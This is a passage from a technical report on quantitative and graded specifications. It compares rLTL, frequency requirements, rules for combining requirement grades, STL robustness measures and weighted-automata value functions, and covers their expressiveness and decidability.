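The table adds three traces to the original ones. The fading-fault trace has faults only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the growing-outage trace, the k-th outage lasts k steps and follows 99k good steps. The mostly-bad trace is good only at every hundredth step.

| Trace | rLTL value of G good | Long-run share of good steps | Good in at least 95% of steps |
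|---|---|---|---|
| Bad start | 0111 | 1 | yes |
| Fading faults | 0011 | 1 | yes |
| Rare faults | 0011 | 0.99 | yes |
| Growing outages | 0011 | 0.99 | yes |
| Mostly bad | 0011 | 0.01 | no |
| Late collapse | 0001 | 0 | no |

The value 0011 covers four of the six traces, from one whose faults almost disappear to one that is bad 99% of the time. Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that rLTL distinguishes only zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. rLTL also ranks any finite number of faults above any recurring fault, so a trace that starts with a billion bad steps ranks above one with a fault every billion steps.

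The frequency requirement separates the rare faults from the mostly-bad trace, but it is unaffected by any finite stretch. A system that is bad for its first billion steps and good afterwards has a share of good steps equal to 1, the same as a system that never fails. rLTL does slightly better here, since it gives the first system 0111 and the second 1111.

Neither distinguishes the rare faults from the growing outages. If a medical ventilator runs in one-second steps, a patient may not notice one missed second in every hundred, but the 300th growing outage stops the ventilator for five minutes. A specifier who foresees this can add the LTL formula F G (good ∨ X good ∨ X X good), which limits outages to two steps from some point on and still accepts the bad start. If any fixed limit is acceptable, Prompt-LTL has a version of "eventually" that requires the wait to be bounded without specifying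 the bound. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines Prompt-LTL with rLTL without increasing complexity.

All these grades concern infinite traces, and a finite lifetime can again reverse the ranking. Someone who requires 99.5% reliability over the first 1,000 steps would accept only the late collapse, which both approaches rank last in the long run.

A 95% requirement also does not reward a controller for exceeding 95%. Using the share of good steps as the grade would, but the grade would be a mean payoff, with a reward of 1 for each good step.

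## When a good grade on one requirement hides a bad grade on another

When the grade is the share of good steps, good steps make up for bad ones. Requirements can make up for each other in the same way when a specifier combines their grades into one total. A rule for combining grades allows compensation if the lowest grade can fall without lowering the total, as long as another grade rises. It also matters to anyone who maximises or reads the total whether raising any single grade always raises it, and whether a total of 1 still means that every grade is 1.

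Suppose a delivery robot can behave in three ways, with (safety, delivery) grades of (0.3, 1.0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). The table includes a fourth behaviour for comparison. The lexicographic rule ranks behaviours by safety and uses delivery only to break ties.

| Rule | (0.3, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
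| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally weighted mean | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lexicographic | third | first | second | fourth |

The minimum and the lexicographic rule rank (0.5, 0.5) first, while the other three rank (0.3, 1.0) first because its perfect delivery score outweighs its poor safety score.

The minimum gives (0.3, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.3) the same grade, so a learner whose first grade is 0.3 gains nothing by raising delivery above 0.3 and loses nothing by letting it fall back to 0.3. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 whenever the two grades add up to 1 or less, so improvements within that range don't count either. The mean rises with every improvement, and so does the product unless the other grade is 0. The lexicographic rule also ranks every improvement higher, but it ranks (0.501, 0) above (0.5, 1.0). *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*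 (2026) applies an order of this kind to motion planning.

Under all four numerical rules, a total of 1 means that both grades are 1, but the rules differ in what a slightly lower total guarantees. Under the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule, the total never exceeds the lowest grade, so a total of 0.9 means that every grade is at least 0.9. Under the mean, ten equally weighted requirements can total 0.9 even if one of them fails completely. When the product is used for ranking, a higher grade on one requirement can make up for a lower grade on another, but if the product meets a threshold, every grade meets it too. Such a threshold is strict, since ten grades of 0.9 have a product of only 0.35.

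Under a weighted mean, the behaviour (0.3, 1.0) ranks first unless safety has more than five sevenths of the weight, in which case (0.5, 0.5) does. No weights put (0.4, 0.6) first, because the point halfway between the other two, (0.4, 0.75), has the same safety grade and a higher delivery grade.

### When a weighted sum represents someone's preferences

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on multi-attribute utility theory gives conditions under which adding up grades is legitimate. With three or more requirements, the main condition is that how a person trades off any two of them does not depend on the grades of the others. If the preferences are also continuous, a sum of the grades represents them, possibly after each grade is rescaled. With only two requirements, a further consistency condition is needed.

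The product passes this test for positive grades, since its logarithm is a sum. The minimum fails because the effect of small changes in safety and delivery depends on the grade for battery life. If battery life has grade 0.2 and the other two grades are higher, these changes don't affect the minimum, but they can if battery life has grade 1. The lexicographic rule fails on continuity, since an arbitrarily small loss of safety outweighs any gain in delivery.

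A weighted sum of the raw grades also requires that raising safety from 0.1 to 0.2 be worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. With the product, a small gain in one grade is worth more of the other when the first grade is lower. If safety and delivery are both 0.5, a small gain in safety is worth the same amount of delivery, but if safety is 0.3 and delivery is 1.0, it is worth more than three times as much.

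When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum can misrepresent someone's preferences even with perfectly chosen weights. Suppose one gamble gives the robot an even chance of meeting both requirements fully or failing both. A second gives it an even chance of being perfectly safe but delivering nothing, or delivering perfectly but being completely unsafe. Anyone whose preferences fit a weighted sum must be indifferent between the two, because each requirement has the same chance of success in both. Under the minimum or the product, the first gamble has an expected overall grade of 0.5 and the second has 0. Someone who wants the robot to be safe *and* to deliver probably prefers the first gamble, and no weighted sum can represent that preference.

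Taking the minimum, which rules out compensation, ranks (0.50, 0.50) above (0.49, 1.00) and so gives up half the deliveries for 0.01 of safety. A designer who finds that absurd is willing to trade some safety for deliveries, and can write that tradeoff into the formula by allowing compensation. But the same exchange rate then also applies in cases the designer never considered. With equal weights, a fall in safety from 0.3 to 0 lowers the total by as much as a fall from 1 to 0.7, so an agent that maximises the total will let safety fall to 0 if the delivery grade rises by slightly more than 0.3.

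### Robustness in signal temporal logic

Researchers have studied these choices most closely in signal temporal logic, or STL, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring real-valued signals such as position and temperature. Its propositions are inequalities h(x) ≥ 0, and its temporal operators have time windows, so F[0,10] φ requires φ to hold at some time in the next ten seconds. The standard grade, called robustness, can be any real number. The robustness of h(x) ≥ 0 is the current value of h(x), and the robustness of ¬φ is that of φ with its sign reversed. The other operators take minima and maxima as before, but G and F take them only over the steps in their windows.

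A positive score means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the signal violates it. This property is called soundness. A score of 0 is a borderline case.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person for ten seconds and come within 2 metres of a shelf at some point. If its closest distances are 1.4 metres from the person and 0.5 metres from the shelf, the two parts score 0.4 and 1.5, and the conjunction scores the minimum, 0.4. This minimum has a clear physical meaning, since no error smaller than 0.4 metres in the distances can change the verdict. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes these minimum and maximum rules as still the most common in testing and monitoring.

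The minimum is harder to interpret when the requirements use different units. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives an example in which a robot's position, from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and its battery level, from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the score, which is the minimum of the two margins, is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. Mehdipour and colleagues conclude that designers should normalise the signals. Under their normalisation, however, position 6 scores 0.1, and the minimum is still the same for every battery level from 40 upwards. The choice of scale therefore acts as a weight, even though the minimum has no explicit weights.

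The minimum also lets early events hide later ones. Once a drone has come within 0.1 metres of its safety limit, "always" can never score above 0.1, so later margins of 0.2 metres and 5 metres give the same score. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a "robustness-to-go" that depends only on the remaining trajectory and the part of the formula still to be satisfied. In simulation, a controller that replanned as it went performed better with this score than with the traditional one. During a reinforcement learning episode, later events are still unknown, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that contains every score the finished episode could have.

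### Scores based on averages

Mehdipour and colleagues define arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which replaces the minimum and maximum with averages. All scores lie between −1 and 1. If every conjunct has a positive score, the rule adds 1 to each score, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. Otherwise, it counts positive scores as 0 and takes the arithmetic mean.

Scores of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2, while 0.2 and 1 give 0.55. For the delivery robot, the rule gives 0.61 for (0.3, 1.0) and 0.50 for both other behaviours, to two decimals. If safety is negative, no delivery score can make the total positive, but a high one can still compensate for poor safety when failures are compared. A robot with scores of −0.9 for safety and 1 for delivery gets −0.45, which is higher than the −0.5 of a robot with −0.5 on both.

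Unlike the minimum, the average does not show how large a disturbance the verdict can withstand. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a positive score as a margin within which disturbances cannot change the verdict, but their own example contradicts this. A conjunction whose parts score 0.2 and 1 scores 0.55, yet a drop of 0.25 in the first part violates it.

They also prove that a total of 1 requires every subformula to score 1. This is desirable for conjunctions, but it also applies to disjunctions, so "visit region A or region B" scores only 0.6 if the two parts score 1 and 0.2. "Eventually" is affected similarly. If φ scores 0.5 at one of four time points and fails at the rest, F φ scores 0.125, but it scores 0.5 if φ scores 0.5 at all four. The score therefore favours a long visit even if the specifier wanted a brief one. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret this as a request to satisfy φ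 as early and for as long as possible. The order of the time points doesn't affect the average, so arriving early helps only by leaving more time to stay.

Longer visits do help against disturbances. In one test, a simulated robot had to visit two regions, each within its own time window. Mehdipour and colleagues planned one route with a smoothed version of the traditional score and another with AGM robustness, then added random noise to the controls in 100 simulations at various noise levels. The first route, which spent a single time step in each region, failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the second, which spent two steps in one region and three in the other. The improvement seems to come from averaging over time, so the test provides little evidence on whether letting one requirement compensate for another helps.

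### Smoothing the minimum

Many planning algorithms improve a trajectory by following the gradient of its score. The minimum and maximum have kinks where the gradient jumps, and exact methods that avoid gradients can take time exponential in the number of inequalities and time steps. A common remedy replaces the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ with

(1/k) log(eᵏᵃ¹ + … + eᵏᵃᵐ),

and the minimum with the matching expression with its signs reversed. Both approach the exact values as k grows. But the smoothed maximum is always too high, which makes the score unsound. With k = 10, a robot that stops 0.1 metres outside its goal for 11 steps gets a positive score of 0.14 for "eventually goal".

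Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the smoothed minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average that gives the highest values the most weight and never exceeds the true maximum. A positive score then guarantees that a trajectory satisfies the specification, though some satisfying trajectories get negative scores. In a simulated task with an obstacle, an intermediate target and a goal, they ran each method from random starting points for 20 runs or 100 seconds, whichever gave more runs. Mean traditional robustness was 0.174 with their score, −0.120 with the older smoothing and −5.467 with AGM robustness. The AGM result is hard to interpret because those runs used different software and a different optimiser, which stopped after about half a second instead of twelve.

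The smoothing constant k also affects how far one requirement can compensate for another. With k = 10, the smoothed minimum ranks the robot's three behaviours in the same order as the exact minimum. With k = 1, the value Gilpin and colleagues used in this comparison, (0.3, 1.0) scores −0.10, higher than (0.5, 0.5) at −0.19. These two behaviours switch order at about k = 2.8. A designer who lowers k to help the optimiser may therefore let delivery compensate for safety.

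Newer scores spread the gradient more widely. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists two common faults of smooth approximations. One is "locality", where only one critical moment affects the gradient, and the other is "masking", where satisfied parts hide the gradient of violated ones. In an example from *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024), one of nine points on a trajectory has to enter a circle. With a smoothed maximum, the gradient acts mainly on the closest point, which cannot reach the circle because the controls are limited, so the optimisation fails. With a score based on generalised means, the gradient acts on all the points, and a different one reaches the circle.

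The 2026 version of this score is smooth and always has the correct sign. When all parts are positive, it is close to their geometric mean, so it ranks the robot's behaviours as their product does. This ranking is harmless if the formula is only a constraint to satisfy, but it affects which behaviour is chosen if the optimiser maximises the score.

### Desirable properties that conflict

Most improvements to individual conjuncts leave the minimum unchanged, which Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. As a remedy, they propose "shadow-lifting", which requires that raising any one conjunct's score raises the total when all conjuncts have the same nonzero score. They also want the total score to be sound, smooth wherever a single conjunct is lowest, and unaffected by the order of the conjuncts. It should be idempotent, meaning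 that if all conjuncts have the same score, the total equals that score. The total should also lie between the lowest and highest scores, and multiplying every score by a positive constant should multiply the total by that constant.

No score for a conjunction can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one conjunct scores 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity require the total to be 0. Starting from (0, 0), raising either conjunct alone therefore leaves the total at 0. If the function is smooth, raising both by a tiny ε then has no first-order effect either. But idempotence requires the total to be ε when both conjuncts score ε. The generalised-mean score avoids this conflict because it is not exactly idempotent.

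If conjunction is idempotent, shadow-lifting also conflicts with associativity, which lets conjuncts be grouped in any order. Repeated scores drop out, so a conjunction of 1, 1 and 1.1 and a conjunction of 1, 1.1 and 1.1 both reduce to 1 and 1.1 and get the same overall score. Shadow-lifting requires the second to score higher.

Varnai and Dimarogonas construct a score with all the properties they want, but they show that any such score must sometimes fall when a conjunct improves. Take a robot graded 0.3 on both requirements, and use the constant from their experiments. If only its delivery grade improves, the total rises to 0.328 when that grade reaches about 0.43, then falls back to 0.301 when it reaches 1.0. The score therefore discourages the learner from improving delivery beyond about 0.43.

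They tested the score on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 learning runs per setting. The table shows the share of runs that found a feasible solution. "Guidance" is a controller that steers the robot's early exploration.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New score | 60% | 100% | 100% |

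Learning with the new score satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than learning with the minimum, but without guidance it failed in six more runs. Shadowing evidently slowed learning here but did not prevent it.

Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, compared six scores on a simulated robot arm that had to visit three regions in set time windows. Each experiment tried 60 settings of nine parameters. With Bayesian optimisation, 12.7% of attempts succeeded under the minimum, 20.0% under AGM, 27.4% under Varnai and Dimarogonas's score and 29.9% under Gilpin and colleagues' score. The choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice of score. With an evolutionary optimiser, at most 6.7% of attempts (four in 60) succeeded under any score.

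Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used a proof assistant to compare seven logics whose formulas can guide the training of neural networks. They completed Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof of shadow-lifting, which had omitted some cases. The product also has shadow-lifting, but the minimum and the Łukasiewicz conjunction do not. They found that none of the seven logics has every property they considered desirable.

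### Different rules within one system

Adalat and Belardinelli's reward monitors take a minimum within each formula and a weighted sum across formulas, and they apply a veto once the agent violates a safety formula. Moving a requirement from one formula to another can therefore change whether good grades on other requirements make up for a bad grade on it.

In their cart-and-pole task, keeping the pole balanced is a safety formula with weight 4, and reaching the goal position has weight 2. If the three pairs of grades stood for balance and position, the rewards would be 3.2 for (0.3, 1.0), 3.0 for (0.5, 0.5) and 2.8 for (0.4, 0.6). The pair with the lowest balance grade would get the highest reward, even though balance has twice the weight of position. The measure of task completion uses equal weights, so under it (0.3, 1.0) leads by even more.

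The veto does not prevent this, because it applies only when a safety formula is false (value 0). A pole on the verge of falling, with grades (0.01, 1.0), still scores 2.04, more than the 1.8 for (0.3, 0.3). The designer could instead set a higher floor, for example by requiring a safety grade of at least 0.4 and maximising delivery among the behaviours that meet it. That rule selects (0.4, 0.6), the one behaviour that no weighted mean ranks first.

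## What number an automaton gives an infinite behaviour

Instead of writing a formula, a specifier can put numbers directly on the transitions of a finite automaton. *Quantitative Languages*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, defines such weighted automata for infinite traces. Each transition has a rational weight, so a run on an infinite trace produces an infinite sequence of weights. A value function turns this sequence into a single number. If the automaton is nondeterministic and a trace has several runs, the trace gets the value of its best run, or the supremum of the values if there is no best run. With weights 0 and 1, this generalises the usual rule that one accepting run is enough. The older theory of weighted automata, which combines weights using the two operations of a semiring, began with finite traces.

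### Seven value functions

The table shows the value that a one-state automaton gives each of the three traces from the start of the report under the common value functions. The automaton has a weight of 1 on good steps and 0 on bad steps. The discounted sum uses λ = 0.99 and is scaled so that its maximum is 1.

| Value function | Value of a run | Boolean counterpart | Bad start | Rare faults | Late collapse |
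|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf | lowest weight | G good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LimInf | lowest weight that recurs for ever | F G good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LimSup | highest weight that recurs for ever | G F good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sup | highest weight | F good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean payoff | long-run average | none | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Discounted sum | sum with weights λⁱ | none | 0.904 | 0.994 | 0.99996 |

The first four functions generalise Boolean acceptance conditions. LimSup, for example, generalises the Büchi condition. Their values for each trace, read from top to bottom, are the four digits that robust LTL assigns to G good. These functions suit quantities such as peak power consumption, which is a Sup. Mean payoff and discounted sum have no Boolean counterpart, and they rank the three traces in opposite orders. The first thousand steps account for all but 0.004% of the total weight in the discounted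 sum but have no effect on the mean payoff.

The seventh function is the upper mean payoff, which takes the highest level to which the running averages keep returning. The version used so far, the lower mean payoff, takes the lowest. The two agree on every trace that ends in a repeating loop, including these three, but they can be as far apart as possible on others. *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which blocks of two labels alternate, and the length of each new block is the square of the number of steps before it: 1, 1, 4, 36, 1,764 and so on. Later blocks are so long that each one, by its end, makes up nearly all of the trace so far. If the labels are "good" and "bad", each has a lower mean payoff of 0, although every step is one or the other, and an upper mean payoff of 1.

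### Comparing two specifications of a motor

Weights can also represent resource use, which a specification then limits. In *Quantitative Languages*, a two-state automaton A limits the energy a motor may use. It allows 0 units per step for staying off, 2 for staying on, and 10 for changing mode. The commands are "on", "off" and "slow", but in A, "slow" counts as an ordinary change of mode. A more detailed automaton B has a third state for running slowly, and allows 5 units for entering or leaving that state and 1 per step for staying in it.

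B refines A if no trace has a higher value in B than in A. B can refine A even if its weight is higher at some steps. On the trace "slow, on, on, on, …", the weights are 10, 2, 2, 2, … in A and 5, 5, 2, 2, … in B. B's weight is higher at the second step, but B still refines A under the mean payoff. If A is deterministic, an algorithm can check refinement in polynomial time by combining the two automata into one that runs both on the same trace and subtracts A's weight from B's at each step. B refines A exactly when no reachable cycle of the combined automaton has a positive total. For nondeterministic mean-payoff automata, no algorithm can decide refinement in general.

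Whether B refines A also depends on the value function. Suppose the designer of A lowers the weight of switching from on to off to 4. Under Sup, B still refines A, because every trace except "off" forever has value 10 in A and at most 10 in B. Under the mean payoff, B no longer refines A, because the trace that alternates between "on" and "off" has value 10 in B and only 7 in A.

### What each kind of automaton can express

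Some value functions can reproduce the values of others. A deterministic Sup automaton can be modified to store the highest weight so far in its state and emit that weight at every step. The emitted weights never fall and eventually stay constant, so their LimInf, LimSup and mean payoff all equal the Sup of the original weights.

Nondeterminism does not make Sup or LimInf automata more expressive, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it does make LimSup, mean-payoff and discounted-sum automata more expressive. The formula F G good illustrates this for mean payoff. A nondeterministic mean-payoff automaton can guess when the last fault has passed, like the Büchi automaton for F G p at the start of the report. It emits 0 before the guess and 1 at each good step after it, but if another fault occurs after the guess, it emits 0 for ever. The best run on a trace therefore has value 1 if the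 faults stop and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic automaton cannot guess when the last fault has passed. Any cycle it can follow on good steps alone must have an average weight of at least 1, because a trace could reach the cycle and stay in it without further faults. A trace with a fault every million steps therefore also gets a value close to 1, although F G good is false on it.

Even nondeterministic mean-payoff automata cannot express G F good, although a two-state deterministic Büchi automaton can. Suppose a mean-payoff automaton gave 1 to every trace with infinitely many good steps and 0 to all others. Every cycle it can follow on bad steps alone must have an average of at most 0, since otherwise a trace that is bad from some point on would get a positive value. If the automaton has ten states and no weight above 1, and a trace is good only at every hundredth step, then at most nine of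 the 99 steps between good steps lie outside such cycles. Each hundred steps therefore contribute at most 10 to the total, and the trace gets at most 0.1 instead of 1. A larger automaton fails in the same way on a trace whose good steps are rarer. Allowing values other than 0 and 1 does not help, because no mean-payoff automaton can leave a gap between the values of the two groups of traces.

Sup, LimInf and LimSup automata are limited in a different way. Each of them has only finitely many possible values, so none can compute a long-run share. The full hierarchy is short:

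- Sup automata are the weakest of the classes other than discounted sum, and the LimSup, LimInf and mean-payoff classes all include them.
- Nondeterministic LimSup and nondeterministic mean-payoff automata both include LimInf automata, but neither includes the other.
- Discounted-sum automata stand apart. They include none of the other classes, and none of the others includes them.

A discounted-sum automaton cannot express F good, because it gives almost the same value to two traces that agree for long enough. If it could express F good, it would give 1 to every trace that is bad for n steps and good afterwards, however large n is. The trace that is always bad would then also get 1, when it should get 0.

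### Minimum, maximum and sum

Temporal formulas let a specifier combine requirements freely. A class of automata allows this only if it can express the combined grade whenever it can express the separate ones. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, shows that classes differ widely in whether they can. The table uses the lower mean payoff, and its last column corresponds to negation.

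| Automata | Maximum | Minimum | Sum | 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup, LimInf | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LimSup, deterministic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LimSup, nondeterministic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean payoff, deterministic | no | no | no | no |
| Mean payoff, nondeterministic | yes | no | no | no |
| Discounted sum, deterministic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Discounted sum, nondeterministic | yes | no | yes | no |

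A nondeterministic automaton can always take the maximum of two automata by choosing at the start which one to follow, but it cannot always take the minimum. Suppose a server handles client a or client b at each step, and a specifier wants to grade it by the share of time given to the less-served client. If the server eventually handles only a, the grade should be 0, so a mean-payoff automaton for this grade can have no cycle on a-steps alone with a positive average. The same holds for b. But then a trace that alternates between long blocks of a and equally long blocks of b gets a value close to 0, when it should get ½. So although a mean-payoff automaton can compute either client's share, it cannot compute the smaller of the two, which is the conjunction a specifier would want.

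Mean-payoff automata cannot always express the sum of two mean payoffs. For example, the lower mean payoffs of "good" and "bad" add up to 1 on any trace that ends in a loop, but to 0 on the trace with rapidly growing blocks, and no single mean-payoff automaton can match both results.

Mean-payoff automaton expressions solve this by allowing the operations explicitly. An expression combines deterministic mean-payoff automata, each using the lower or the upper average, with maximum, minimum and sum. Negation needs no separate operation, because negating a lower average gives the upper average of the negated weights, and vice versa. Expressions can define the grade for the less-served client, and all the usual questions about them are decidable, including whether one expression's value ever exceeds another's.

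The decision method first works out which combinations of values the component automata can produce on a single trace. Traces that end in loops give weighted averages of the values of cycles. For the shares of "good" and "bad", these are the points on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Other traces add the coordinate-wise minima of such points, which fills in the triangle down to (0, 0). The algorithm then applies the expression's operations to this set to get the range of possible grades. The original version takes quadruply exponential time, and *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression* (Velner, 2011) re-examines the complexity. Expressions and nondeterministic automata can each define some grades that the other cannot.

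### Thresholds that no finite automaton can check

For any LTL[F] formula and threshold, ordinary LTL can describe the set of traces whose value reaches the threshold. For Sup, LimInf and LimSup automata, a Büchi automaton can recognise the corresponding set. For automata that use mean payoffs or discounted sums, a Büchi automaton may not be able to recognise it.

No Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces on which the long-run share of good steps is 1. If one did, it would accept the fading-fault trace from the section on frequencies, which has faults only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its accepting run on that trace would take some accepting transition infinitely often, so two of these occurrences would have a fault between them. Repeating the stretch from one to the other for ever would give another trace that the automaton accepts. But faults would recur at a fixed rate in this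 new trace, so its share of good steps would be below 1, contradicting the assumption.

Discounted sums are difficult because the verdict may depend on an exact amount. If λ is a rational number above ½ and each good step has weight 1, some trace has a sum of exactly 1, but no finite prefix of it settles whether the sum will reach 1. An automaton would have to store the amount still missing, divided by the current discount, and on this trace that value never repeats.

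The problem disappears if the threshold is isolated, meaning that no trace has a value within some fixed distance of it. A finite automaton can then recognise the set for any discounted-sum automaton and for any deterministic mean-payoff automaton, and small changes to the weights leave the set unchanged. This is of limited use for mean payoffs. Within any group of states that can all reach one another, an automaton can produce every average between those of the group's worst and best cycles. An isolated threshold must lie outside all these ranges, so whether a trace belongs to the set depends only on the group in which its run ends up.

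The grades are more robust than the verdicts. Changing every weight by at most ε changes a mean payoff by at most ε, but it can change an unscaled discounted sum by as much as ε/(1 − λ), which is 100ε when λ = 0.99.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that any mean-payoff automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 can be converted into an equivalent one that uses only the weights 0 and 1. The new automaton stores the accumulated fraction in its state and emits a 1 whenever the total reaches a whole unit, so a weight of ½ at every step becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The grade is therefore the share of steps on which a finite automaton emits a 1. This conversion fails for discounted sums, because a delayed weight counts for less.

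### Averaging over requests instead of steps

A plain mean-payoff automaton cannot compute average response time, because a mean payoff can never exceed the automaton's largest weight, while an average response time can be arbitrarily long. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2015), in *Nested Weighted Automata*, solve this with two levels of automata. A master automaton reads the whole trace and starts a new sub-automaton at each request. Each sub-automaton returns the number of steps until the matching grant, and the master averages these numbers. Many sub-automata may run at once, because requests can overlap.

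Suppose a request arrives every ten steps and the waits alternate between 1 and 4 steps. An ordinary mean-payoff automaton that assigns weight 1 to each waiting step gives the value 0.25, the share of time spent waiting. The nested automaton gives 2.5, the average wait. Adding idle time between requests lowers the first value but does not change the second, so the nested automaton avoids a weakness of the frequency requirements discussed earlier.

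Under this definition, a run counts only if every sub-automaton finishes and the master receives infinitely many results. A trace in this model takes the lowest value among the runs that count, or infinity if none do. A server that never answers one request therefore gets an infinite response time, as it should. Oddly, so does a server that immediately answers its only three requests and then receives no more.

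An algorithm can decide in exponential space whether some trace has an average response time below a given limit. But the corresponding question is undecidable for nested automata whose sub-automata can add negative as well as positive weights and whose master takes the highest result instead of the average, even if the automata are deterministic.

### What a finite prefix can settle

Monitors and agents see only a finite prefix of a trace, so it matters how much that prefix limits the grade. In Boolean verification, a requirement is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite prefix, as a single fault does for G good. It is a liveness property if no finite prefix rules out success, as with F good. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction to grades using claims of the form "the value of this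 trace is at least v". A property is safe if every false claim of this kind can be refuted from some finite prefix of the trace. It is live if every trace below the maximum value has some false claim that none of its finite prefixes refutes.

The shortest response time on a trace is safe, since one response after three steps is enough to show that the minimum is at most 3. The longest response time is co-safe, which is the dual property, because a wait of twenty steps shows that the maximum is at least 20. The average response time is neither safe nor co-safe, because every average is still possible after any finite number of observations.

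Inf automata are always safe, and discounted-sum automata are both safe and co-safe. For example, after ten bad steps, the scaled discounted sum with λ = 0.99 must lie between 0 and 0.904, and this range narrows with each further step. The long-run share of good steps can still take any value from 0 to 1 after any finite number of steps.

Most mean-payoff automata with more than one state lie between these extremes. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) models the average power consumption of a device with a high-power and a low-power mode, in which starting in high-power mode is irreversible. Staying in high-power mode gives the value 6, the device's maximum, and staying in low-power mode gives 2. After enough low-power steps, a monitor can lower its upper bound to 4, but never below, because some continuation still averages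 4 however long the device has stayed in low-power mode.

These upper bounds define the safety closure of a property, which gives each trace the lowest upper bound that its finite prefixes establish. In the example, the closure has value 4 on the low-power trace. Every graded property is the minimum of its safety closure and some live property, so the live property must have value 2 on this trace. That value depends on what the device does for ever. Since a mean payoff ignores any finite stretch, the upper bound can fall only when the automaton can no longer reach its better cycles. A monitor for a mean payoff can therefore detect the loss of those cycles, but not a long run of poor performance from which the system could still recover.

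The software tool QuAK computes safety closures and these decompositions for all the value functions above except the discounted sum. It can also explain an answer by returning an example trace with a finite start and a repeating loop. Whether a mean-payoff automaton is safe is decidable, even though equivalence of two such automata is not.

### Grading a system instead of a trace

A controller or policy usually produces many traces, whose grades must be combined into one number. Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Language Automata*, add an aggregator that takes the worst, best or expected value of the automaton's grades over all the traces a system can produce. If a policy produces each of the report's three traces with probability one third, its expected mean payoff is 0.66, its worst is 0 and its best is 1.

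The aggregated value need not be the value of any single trace of the system. For example, traces with at least one fault can have discounted sums arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1, because delaying the first fault by a step would always raise the sum.

For a deterministic automaton and a finite-state system, an algorithm can compute the worst, best and expected values in polynomial time. For a nondeterministic mean-payoff automaton, which gives each trace the value of its best run, no algorithm can compute the worst or expected value for every system. None of these values measures the variance of the grades. A policy that always scores 0.5 has the same expected value as one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the worst and best values distinguish them.

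## Why graded specifications are hard to compare and to determinise

Someone who revises a specification will want to know whether the new version ever gives a behaviour a higher grade than the old one. For deterministic automata, an algorithm can check this by subtracting the new automaton's weight from the old one's at each step, as in the motor example. Suppose both automata discount with λ = 0.99. The old one gives 0.01 for every good step, and the new one gives 0.01 per step until the first fault and 0 afterwards. The difference is 0 until the first fault and never negative after it, so the new version never gives a higher grade.

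For nondeterministic automata, which give each trace the value of its best run, there may be no algorithm that answers the question. The table follows a summary by Chalupa and colleagues. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and "open" means that nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

| Question about nondeterministic automata | Inf, Sup, LimInf, LimSup | Mean payoff | Discounted sum |
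|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness: does some trace have a value of at least v? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Universality: does every trace? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
| Inclusion: is A's value never above B's? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
| Equivalence: are the two values always equal? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |

For deterministic automata, all of these questions take polynomial time.

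Emptiness is easy to check because it depends only on whether one good run exists, and an algorithm can search the automaton's graph for the best run. Universality requires a good run for every trace, and two traces that agree for a long time may need different runs from the start. This difficulty is less severe for the value functions in the first column because each automaton has only finitely many values. Inclusion can then be checked by asking, for each value v, whether B reaches v whenever A does, which is a question about ordinary automata.

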